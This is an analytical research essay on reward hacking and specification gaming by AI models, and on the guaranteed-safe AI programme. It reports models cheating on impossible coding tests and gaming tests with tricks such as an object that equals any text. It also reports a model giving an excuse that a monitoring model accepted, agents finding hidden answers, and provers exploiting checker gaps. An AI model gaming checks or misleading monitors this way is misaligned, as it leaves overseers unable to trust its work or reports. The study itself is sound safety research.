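Researchers can count exploits without a judge if no honest solution can pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) applies this approach to coding models. It uses a language model to change the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the task description. In one task, the tested model must write a function that counts certain integers in a range. For one input the right answer is 2, but the changed test requires 3. In a second version of each task, the tests contradict each other. The instructions tell the tested model to follow the description, to stop if a test is wrong, and not to edit the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

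Of the tasks, 349 came from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, whose tasks are much shorter. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong test. In one solution to a contradictory test, it replaced an error code with an object that evaluates as equal to any text, so the object matched both of the different codes in the test.

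Zhong and colleagues compared eight models from three developers and concluded that stronger models generally cheat more. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. The developers also train their models differently, so a difference between GPT-5 and another company's model may have little to do with ability. Newer models in the same family have usually had different training against cheating too.

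Changes to the set-up had effects at least as large as differences between models, though the model itself stayed the same:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 49% | 12% |
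| Several submissions instead of one | average of all models, SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 33% | 38% |

The loosest instructions tell the model to pass all the tests, so a model that cheats under them is partly following instructions. The results with the option to stop are more informative. GPT-5 was just as able to cheat when it had this option, but mostly didn't. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In the last row, a larger budget had the expected effect, but a modest one.

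The same models cheat at very different rates on different benchmarks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that four models cheated on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of tasks in *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark. A model can usually pass EvilGenie tasks honestly, so p is well above 0, and the model often solves a task honestly when it could have found an exploit.

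This may also explain why results on difficulty conflict. In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form. In Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, which plants a vulnerability in tasks that can also be solved honestly, models cheated more on hard tasks. When p is 0, difficulty can affect only q, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that shortcuts are harder to build in complicated projects. When honest solutions exist, a harder task lowers p, and the share of exploits rises. *BAITBENCH* (2026) fits this explanation too. It gives agents machine-learning tasks with an optional shortcut, and 57.1% of the judges' verdicts on submitted solutions were reward hacking. The rate fell as the datasets grew, which the paper attributes to the honest signal being easier to learn from more data.

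If p rises with ability, stronger models should exploit less on ordinary tasks, and some results fit this. In EvilGenie, exploitation rates trend downward as Anthropic's reasoning models get more capable, although o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and held-out tests. Nearly all do very well on the visible tests, and the stronger models' scores drop less on the held-out ones. But that gap includes honest mistakes as well as exploits, and SpecBench measures ability by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that it calls a coarse proxy. EvilGenie also warns that exploitation may simply have moved to harder tasks. In that case, a benchmark with fixed tasks would show a decline even if the rate at the edge of the models' ability stayed the same.

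Judges are another source of error, since outside ImpossibleBench someone usually has to decide what counts as an exploit. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check transcripts for cheating, and the models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified a wrong result as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. If stronger models give more convincing excuses, measured exploit rates could fall as ability rises even if the true rates don't.

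### Ability, tendency and training

A system's ability to exploit is how often it can find an unintended solution when asked for one. Its tendency to exploit is how often it submits one when it could instead submit an honest solution or admit failure. A system can be high in one and low in the other. GPT-5 had a high ability and a fairly low tendency when it was given the option to stop. A search program like Prophet has no tendency in this sense, because it always submits the first solution that passes.

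Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench gives further evidence that making an exploit easier to find does not necessarily make models use it more. Its prompts reveal progressively more about the planted vulnerability, which if anything makes it easier to find, yet most models cheated less as the prompts revealed more. However, one model cheated more often with a general warning (59.8%) than without it (47.7%), and still cheated in 16.3% of runs when the prompt forbade reading the relevant directory. BAITBENCH found that a prompt about valid methods lowered cheating by only about 6 percentage points overall, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 8 points more with it.

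Samples also may not be independent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten consecutive games of Wordle and could find a hidden copy of the solution. They often took several games to find it, but after hacking once they were much more likely to hack again. The paper calls hacking addictive, but part of this increase may be a selection effect. If half the runs always cheated and the other half never did, the overall rate would be 50% and the rate after a first hack would be 100%, though no run had changed its behaviour. The gap between the two rates therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from the model's memory of its earlier success.

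Training on the checker's verdicts changes q itself. In the first example, 9% of accepted solutions are unintended. If a developer trains the model to imitate its accepted solutions perfectly, about 9% of all its attempts will use the loophole, up from 0.01%. On the training problems, the unintended share of accepted solutions stays at 9%. But if the model uses the loophole just as often on a problem it can't solve as intended, the chance of an unintended acceptance in 32 attempts rises from 0.3% to about 95%. Real training produces less exact imitation, so these figures are an upper limit for one round of training.

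DeepSeek's procedure made the problem worse in one respect. In each round of the earlier phase, the model tried the problems that remained unsolved. These had the smallest p, so the accepted proofs that went into the training data were the most likely to be exploits. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek then chose problems that were hard but solvable by the current model. If the checker had the same gap then, some of these problems may have been solvable only through it.

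The older evidence that stronger optimizers exploit specifications more also comes from reinforcement learning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four simulated environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, which resembles a loophole that is too hard for weak agents to exploit. But all the agents were trained on the flawed reward and had no other statement of their task, so the result doesn't separate ability from the effect of training, and it doesn't show whether stronger agents are more inclined to exploit flaws.

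In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, posted on the Lean forum in the same month as the DeepSeek discussion, GasStationManager (2025) argued more generally that a prover with enough exploration will find any flaw in its checker, and that the reward will reinforce exploiting it without the developers knowing. He proposed adding false theorems to the training problems as canaries. A false theorem has p = 0, so any accepted proof of one reveals a flaw. With q = 0.0001, 32 attempts at each of a thousand false theorems would produce about three such proofs.

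He also warned that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may end up with models that exploit the checker only on true theorems. Rute pointed out that the false theorems have to be subtle, because a language model may not seriously try to prove a blatantly false statement. He also doubted that there would always be more bugs to find, since a small and carefully inspected checker leaves little to attack. The kernel bugs found since then are evidence against that doubt. But those bugs needed deliberately constructed inputs, which a prover in ordinary training would rarely produce by chance, so his point about making loopholes harder to find still holds.

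### An experiment that would separate them

None of these studies uses a formal checker and varies one kind of optimizer strength while holding the others fixed. A suitable experiment would need provers of several sizes with the same starting data, and two checkers, one strict and one with a known gap.

1. Train two copies of each prover, one on rewards from the checker with the gap and one on rewards from the strict checker.
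2. Give every copy true theorems and subtly false ones, and check its proofs with the faulty checker at budgets from 32 to 8,192 attempts.
3. Recheck every accepted proof with the strict checker and count the exploits.
4. Run the whole test twice, first asking for an honest proof or an admission of failure, then asking the prover to find a fault in the checker.

The second run measures ability, and the difference between the two runs measures tendency. Comparing the two copies of a prover gives the effect of training on the faulty reward. Comparing strictly trained copies of different sizes shows whether ability alone matters. The false theorems give q directly, and the true ones show how much the availability of honest solutions reduces exploitation. The experimenters should repeat the test with several gaps, some easy and some hard to find, since the effect of strength probably depends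 more on how hard a gap is to find than on anything else.

A partial version of this experiment would be easy to run, because DeepSeek released both sizes of its prover and Lean 4.9.0 still has the gap. Anyone with enough computing power could give both models a few hundred false theorems and check their proofs with the old script. The results would show whether the small model really exploits the gap more often than the large one, but not whether its size or its training is the reason.

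## What the cases predict for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to put formal checking around powerful AI in general, so that a machine-checked specification decides which of its outputs may affect the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs. Each has three components besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. For a given output it predicts what would happen, using probabilities where the modellers know them and a range of possibilities where they don't.
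- The safety specification sorts these effects into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
- The verifier proves that the AI or its output meets the safety specification relative to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier has to approve each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a system when people or other AIs are trying to break its safeguards. They compare AI with bridges, since about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since helped engineers cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

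The definition is demanding. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, and the world model should cover every future effect that is relevant to it. Since few systems could meet this soon, Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give "if successfully implemented":

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
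| 1 | trained black-box simulator | judges' intuitions | improvised tests |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, compared with models that people made | plain language, which a black-box AI interprets | standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that human experts have fully audited | hand-written rules for limited properties | randomized tests |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | logical formulas with neural networks for some concepts | automated search for bad inputs |
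| 5 | none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | the same search, using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | everything that humans might want | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | level 7 with known coverage after a finite time |
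| 9 | – | – | proof, or a proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers a verifier strong only from level 8 upwards. Many of the recorded failures had a verifier at level 9 and a specification at level 3. For example, the arbiter that never grants provably satisfies its formula on every possible input, but the formula is a hand-written rule for a limited property, so a better verifier would have approved it too. The qualifier "if successfully implemented" also matters, because human review can miss errors, as CLEVER's faulty reference specifications showed.

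### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is paying for tools to build such systems. Dalrymple launched the programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. According to the current programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), by the new director, Nora Ammann, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a gatekeeper that checks its outputs.

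AI improved faster than the planners expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized models to building tools. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen no team for the cancelled strand, because he expected general-purpose models to gain the necessary abilities anyway.

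ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Some physical work continues, including by a team that has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now working with industrial partners. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA says its toolkit is still being built and tested. It has not yet presented a deployed physical system with a safety certificate.

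Cybersecurity is the field in which world models are easiest to get right, because a program's behaviour follows largely from its code. ARIA says it moved there because of the speed of AI progress, so the move isn't evidence that physical applications failed. Software also has a good precedent in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by the programme's testers, including on a manned helicopter.

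In 2025, Dalrymple's favourite idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. The earlier cases suggest checking its specification for unintended solutions. For example, a firewall that blocks all traffic satisfies the rule that no unauthorized message may pass. The specification must therefore also require that authorized messages get through, assuming the network is working. Attackers will then look for parts that the theorems don't cover, as Claude did with the archive parser in lean-zip.

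### Where each kind of failure would strike

The table assigns the recorded kinds of failure to the components of a guaranteed-safe system.

| Kind of failure | Recorded example | Component | Measured frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes an assumption fail | robot parks where the obstacle has to go | world model, or conditions in the specification | none |
| A rule is never triggered | controller never starts a transfer | specification | about 20% of formulas in first runs at IBM |
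| The system does nothing | supervisor closes every door it can | specification | none |
| A requirement is missing | GenProg deletes a feature | specification, or world model if it lacks the quantity | 105 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches |
| The translation is wrong | 1/4 becomes 0 in a Lean problem | specification and world model | 80 of 161 CLEVER specifications |
| The model describes a different object | network verified in real numbers, run with rounding | world model | none |
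| The checking set-up has a gap | DeepSeek's proofs with "apply?" | whatever acts on the verifier's answer | 1 of 439 released miniF2F proofs |
| The kernel has an error | Collatz "disproof" | verifier | none |

The frequencies come from very different settings, so they don't show which failure would be most common in a guaranteed-safe system. But most of the rows concern the specification or the world model. In the thesis, Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore aims to help people write and audit them.

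Errors in the verifier could still do more damage here than in mathematics. Ammann's thesis describes a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a proof, so that many AI agents can build on each other's results. If one agent got a false theorem accepted, every other agent could use it to prove anything. Ammann acknowledges that the database is only as reliable as its proof checker and axioms. An independent kernel would reduce this risk with little extra effort.

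One proposal for training the AI could also spread translation errors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model translate mathematical texts into formal statements while a prover tries to prove them. A translation that the prover can prove, and that is as useful in other proofs as the original statement, counts as correct and goes into the training data. A similar loop, with only the verifier as a filter, spread the "assume(false)" trick in AlphaVerus. Requiring usefulness is a better filter, since nobody can apply a theorem whose hypotheses cannot be met. But a false theorem admitted through a bug would look extremely useful because it helps to prove everything.

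### Three bad controllers for a power grid

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which she wrote before she became director, Ammann lists electrical grids among the uses that suit the approach. In a simplified example, a district uses up to 110 megawatts (MW) and is supplied by a line that can safely carry 100 MW. A battery in the district can supply up to 20 MW and stores enough energy that its capacity limit can be ignored. Every five minutes, an AI controller sets the battery's output and the price of charging an electric car. It can also disconnect the district.

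The safety specification requires that the line never carry more than 100 MW. If demand could jump by any amount between two settings, even a good controller might exceed that limit, so the specification assumes that demand rises by at most 10 MW in five minutes.

A careful controller covers any demand above 90 MW from the battery. The line then carries at most 90 MW when the controller makes its choice, and at most 100 after the largest permitted rise. Three other controllers also satisfy the specification:

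- The price cutter behaves like the careful controller until electricity is very cheap. Then, with demand at 70 MW and the battery off, it makes charging free. Thousands of cars start charging, and demand jumps to 110 MW.
- The disconnector cuts off the district and never reconnects it.
- The battery burner runs the battery at its full 20 MW whenever this is cheaper, even on hot days when the battery overheats.

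| Controller | Line stays within 100 MW if the assumption holds | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | yes | the district has power |
| Price cutter | yes | the line carries 110 MW |
| Disconnector | yes | blackout |
| Battery burner | yes | the battery may catch fire |

A verifier could issue a valid certificate for all four. The price cutter's certificate covers only runs in which demand rises slowly, but its own price cut made demand rise fast. The disconnector's certificate is the strongest because its line stays safe even if demand rises fast. The battery burner's certificate does not cover heat because the world model has no variable for temperature.

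To rule out the price cutter, the designer has to include car owners' reaction to prices in the world model and have the verifier prove that demand rises slowly under the controller's own prices. Some synthesis methods check whether the environment could still keep the assumption, but the price cutter would pass that check because the owners could decide not to charge. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues requires both the modeling and the proof in principle, but somebody has to realize that prices matter.

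The disconnector fails if the specification also requires that the district have power. Ammann's thesis suggests another kind of rule, which limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. An AI that never acts and leaves everything to people adds no harm, so it passes however strict the limit is. The disconnector fails this rule if "doing nothing" means that people keep running the grid and a blackout counts as harm.

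No test of the formula will reveal a solution that overheats the battery. An engineer has to think of heat and add it to the model, or someone has to notice that the battery is hot.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend further protection while the system runs. A monitor compares observations with the world model, and a trusted backup controller takes over if they don't match. In the grid, a monitor that reads demand every five minutes may detect the price cutter's jump only after the line has been overloaded for some time. It has to predict the jump to prevent the overload. The backup must also be better than switching everything off, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out for a car in traffic. For cars, they propose a smaller core specification that the backup must meet even outside the expected conditions. This improves on the "assumption → guarantee" form, in which every guarantee lapses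 once an assumption fails. In the grid, the core rule could be that any overload ends within one minute.

### The case for expecting trouble

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have mostly attacked the world model. Ammann's reply quotes an essay by Andrew Dickson, who argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the world, so a guarantee would cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of reality. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had proved that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the state of the world precisely enough to start the calculation. He would find rough estimates of failure rates reasonable, but he thinks advocates are promising a failure rate of zero.

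According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a proof for n steps will succeed in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The grid controller acts 288 times a day. If ε is one in ten thousand, the guaranteed success rate is 97% over a day and practically zero over a year. To guarantee 99% over a year, ε would have to be about one in ten million. Real success rates could be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause an accident.

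However, ε has to cover whatever the AI might do. An estimate based on past operation would be too low for the price cutter, because no human operator ever made charging free. An optimizer that looks for low-cost plans will tend to choose ones whose costs or risks the world model underestimates. So the world model can have loopholes too, and a stronger optimizer may find more of them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was invited to co-author the paper, wrote a comment on Ammann's reply that is harsher than Dickson's essay. He complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but AI in general to argue that it is important. He considers it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound approximations of the world that are also useful, and calls the agenda "vaporware". In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the proposals for biology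 would need about a thousand years of progress. He welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

Many of the recorded failures reveal a different problem, because they happened even though the model was exact. The arbiter's clients and the Dafny function's lists behave exactly as they are described mathematically, so Dickson's objections don't apply, but the outputs were still useless. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a system optimizes for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. A specification may therefore have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning.

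### The replies

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the premise that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. It argues that people can therefore require even an AI they don't understand to prove that each action it recommends is safe. The premise holds in logic, but the programs that check proofs can have bugs, and AI models have helped to find proofs of False in both Rocq and Lean. Still, the record gives more reason for optimism about the verifier than about any other component. Its task is well defined, its bugs are unmistakable once found, and independent kernels can catch many of them.

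Dalrymple makes a similar argument about training. In ARIA's interview, he says a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack" than a set of tests because a proof has to cover all cases. That comparison is right, and GenProg's patches show how weak tests can be. But DeepSeek's checker accepted proofs that the kernel had never verified, and a model is also rewarded for proving a badly written specification.

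In his comments on Ammann's reply, Omohundro explains how a gatekeeper could avoid much of the modelling. For machines that synthesize DNA, he and Tegmark intended a biosafety board to approve a list of safe sequences and the gatekeeper to refuse everything else. Their plan did not involve calculating which sequences are dangerous. The formal specification is a list, so it leaves little room for loopholes. But the board must make the difficult judgement, and a short list limits the system's usefulness. Omohundro also admits that the machine must resist physical tampering.

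In her reply, Ammann accepts that guarantees are about models but denies that the models have to be precise. A model can consist only of the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof based on it holds as long as that claim is true. The 10 MW limit in the grid example is a claim of this kind. She and Martinez Suñé, who now works on the programme at ARIA, also deny that the approach promises a failure rate of zero, since a specification can contain probabilities. Ammann wouldn't use the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on the choices of individual people, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers.

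Her answers on specifications bear most directly on the recorded cases:

- Designers can state the purpose separately from the safety rule, and ask for a system that reaches the goal while avoiding unsafe states. This would exclude the disconnector.
- The verifier may not need a full definition of safety for the main controller. It can check over a short period that a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. In the grid, the AI could choose any battery setting from which the trusted controller can still protect the line.
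- AI tools can search for surprising consequences of a draft specification. Claude's agents did something like this when they helped to expose faults in CLEVER that its curators had missed.
- A formal specification is explicit, so outsiders can audit it. They can't do the same with values that a model has absorbed in training.

These measures are practical, and none of them needs a perfect specification. But the trusted controller works only if its model of the danger is right. It would not stop the battery burner unless that model included heat.

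In her reply, Ammann points out that an AI might hide harmful information in its choice among several acceptable solutions. She suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI can only give it or refuse. This could also expose many loose specifications, a benefit she doesn't claim. The two-client arbiter has several solutions, so the tool would fail to prove uniqueness and the designer would learn that the formula leaves something open. A unique solution can still be wrong, though, as with the AlphaVerus translation that specified a different function. For a real grid, a specification with only one solution would be about as hard to write as the schedule itself. Ammann's fallback is to limit the number of solutions. With 1,024 acceptable schedules, the AI could pass on at most 10 bits of information, but one of the schedules could still be the battery burner's.

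Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification must be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and the pressure to optimize ends there. This would prevent the endless series of ever slower arbiters with ever better scores. Loopholes would still be possible, because the arbiter that never grants a request also satisfies its specification completely.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that developers would have less reason to cut corners because a good specification and world model can serve many systems, while testing costs money for every new AI. Reuse also gives people time to find errors, as when later versions of the miniF2F benchmark gradually fixed its defects. However, any remaining flaw affects every system that relies on the specification, and each new, stronger AI has another chance to find it.

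Finally, they argue that partial success would be worth having. Chips that work only in certain places, remote off-switches and verified sensors may be feasible even if the most ambitious plans fail. The documented cases support this for software, since the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a similar small success, in which his group extracted an algorithm for addition from a neural network, rewrote it in Python, and proved in Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly. Addition is a good place to start because its specification is short and undisputed, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to harder tasks.

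Tegmark also wants to ban artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety limits, much as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. Such a ban would give companies a reason to look for the most lenient specification the law would accept, so somebody other than the developer would have to set or approve the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public and regulators to take part in this, and see the chance for them to do so as a benefit of the approach.

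One commenter who works on guaranteed-safe AI sees it as one layer of protection among several, and so thinks "guaranteed" is a misnomer. The recorded cases support this view, at least for specifications that no one has tested against bad solutions.

### Where the analogy is weak

Most of the evidence comes from small formulas and mathematical theorems, which differ from safety specifications in several ways that matter.

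A theorem usually has one short statement, whereas a safety specification may have hundreds of rules. About 2% of the statements in the audited mathematical benchmarks had a certified defect other than an added axiom. If each of 100 independent rules had a 2% chance of a defect, the chance of at least one defect would be 87%. But a defect in one rule often does no harm, because the output has to satisfy all the others. The battery burner, for example, would fail if any rule about equipment or fire mentioned heat. A larger specification therefore has more errors, but each error may be harder to exploit. Its rules can also contradict each other, and the only outputs that satisfy them all may be ones that do nothing.

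Mathematicians can withdraw a false proof, and Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture did no damage in the three days it stood. Three days of overloads on a power grid can't be undone. Controllers also make thousands of decisions, so a failure rate that is tolerable for a benchmark may be intolerable for them. Ammann's emphasis on recovery and short periods therefore matters more here than in mathematics, though recovery doesn't help with irreversible harms such as the release of a pathogen.

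Experts often caught bad proofs because they knew what a good one would look like, and one side of the bet on flawed Lean proofs is counting on this. An AI's plan for a power grid might look strange because it is clever or because it exploits a gap in the specification, and operators may not be able to tell which. But physical systems provide feedback that theorems don't. People would notice a blackout at once, while a vacuous theorem can go unnoticed in a benchmark for years. The dangerous cases are those with slow or hidden damage, such as battery wear.

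Deliberate attacks on checkers matter more for guaranteed-safe AI than for mathematics. Mathematicians who write their own proofs can mostly ignore them, but Ammann's reply describes guaranteed-safe AI as a way of containing systems that might manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers. Such a system might look for flaws on purpose. Failure rates from ordinary search could then be far too low, and experts' attempts to break a checker are a better guide.

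Finally, the record includes only the failures that somebody discovered. If a flawed output looks right and nobody rechecks it, it goes unrecorded, so the true number of failures is higher than the known one. Successes are also underreported, because people publish surprising failures but rarely report that a verified component worked as intended for years. The seL4 microkernel is one of the few successes in this account.

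Engineers could measure part of the hidden rate before they use a specification by writing controllers they know to be bad, such as the disconnector, the price cutter and the battery burner, and counting how many the verifier approves. VERINA tests specifications for programs in much the same way, with outputs known to be wrong. The engineers' count would cover only the kinds of failure they had thought of, so a low count would be weak evidence against the others.
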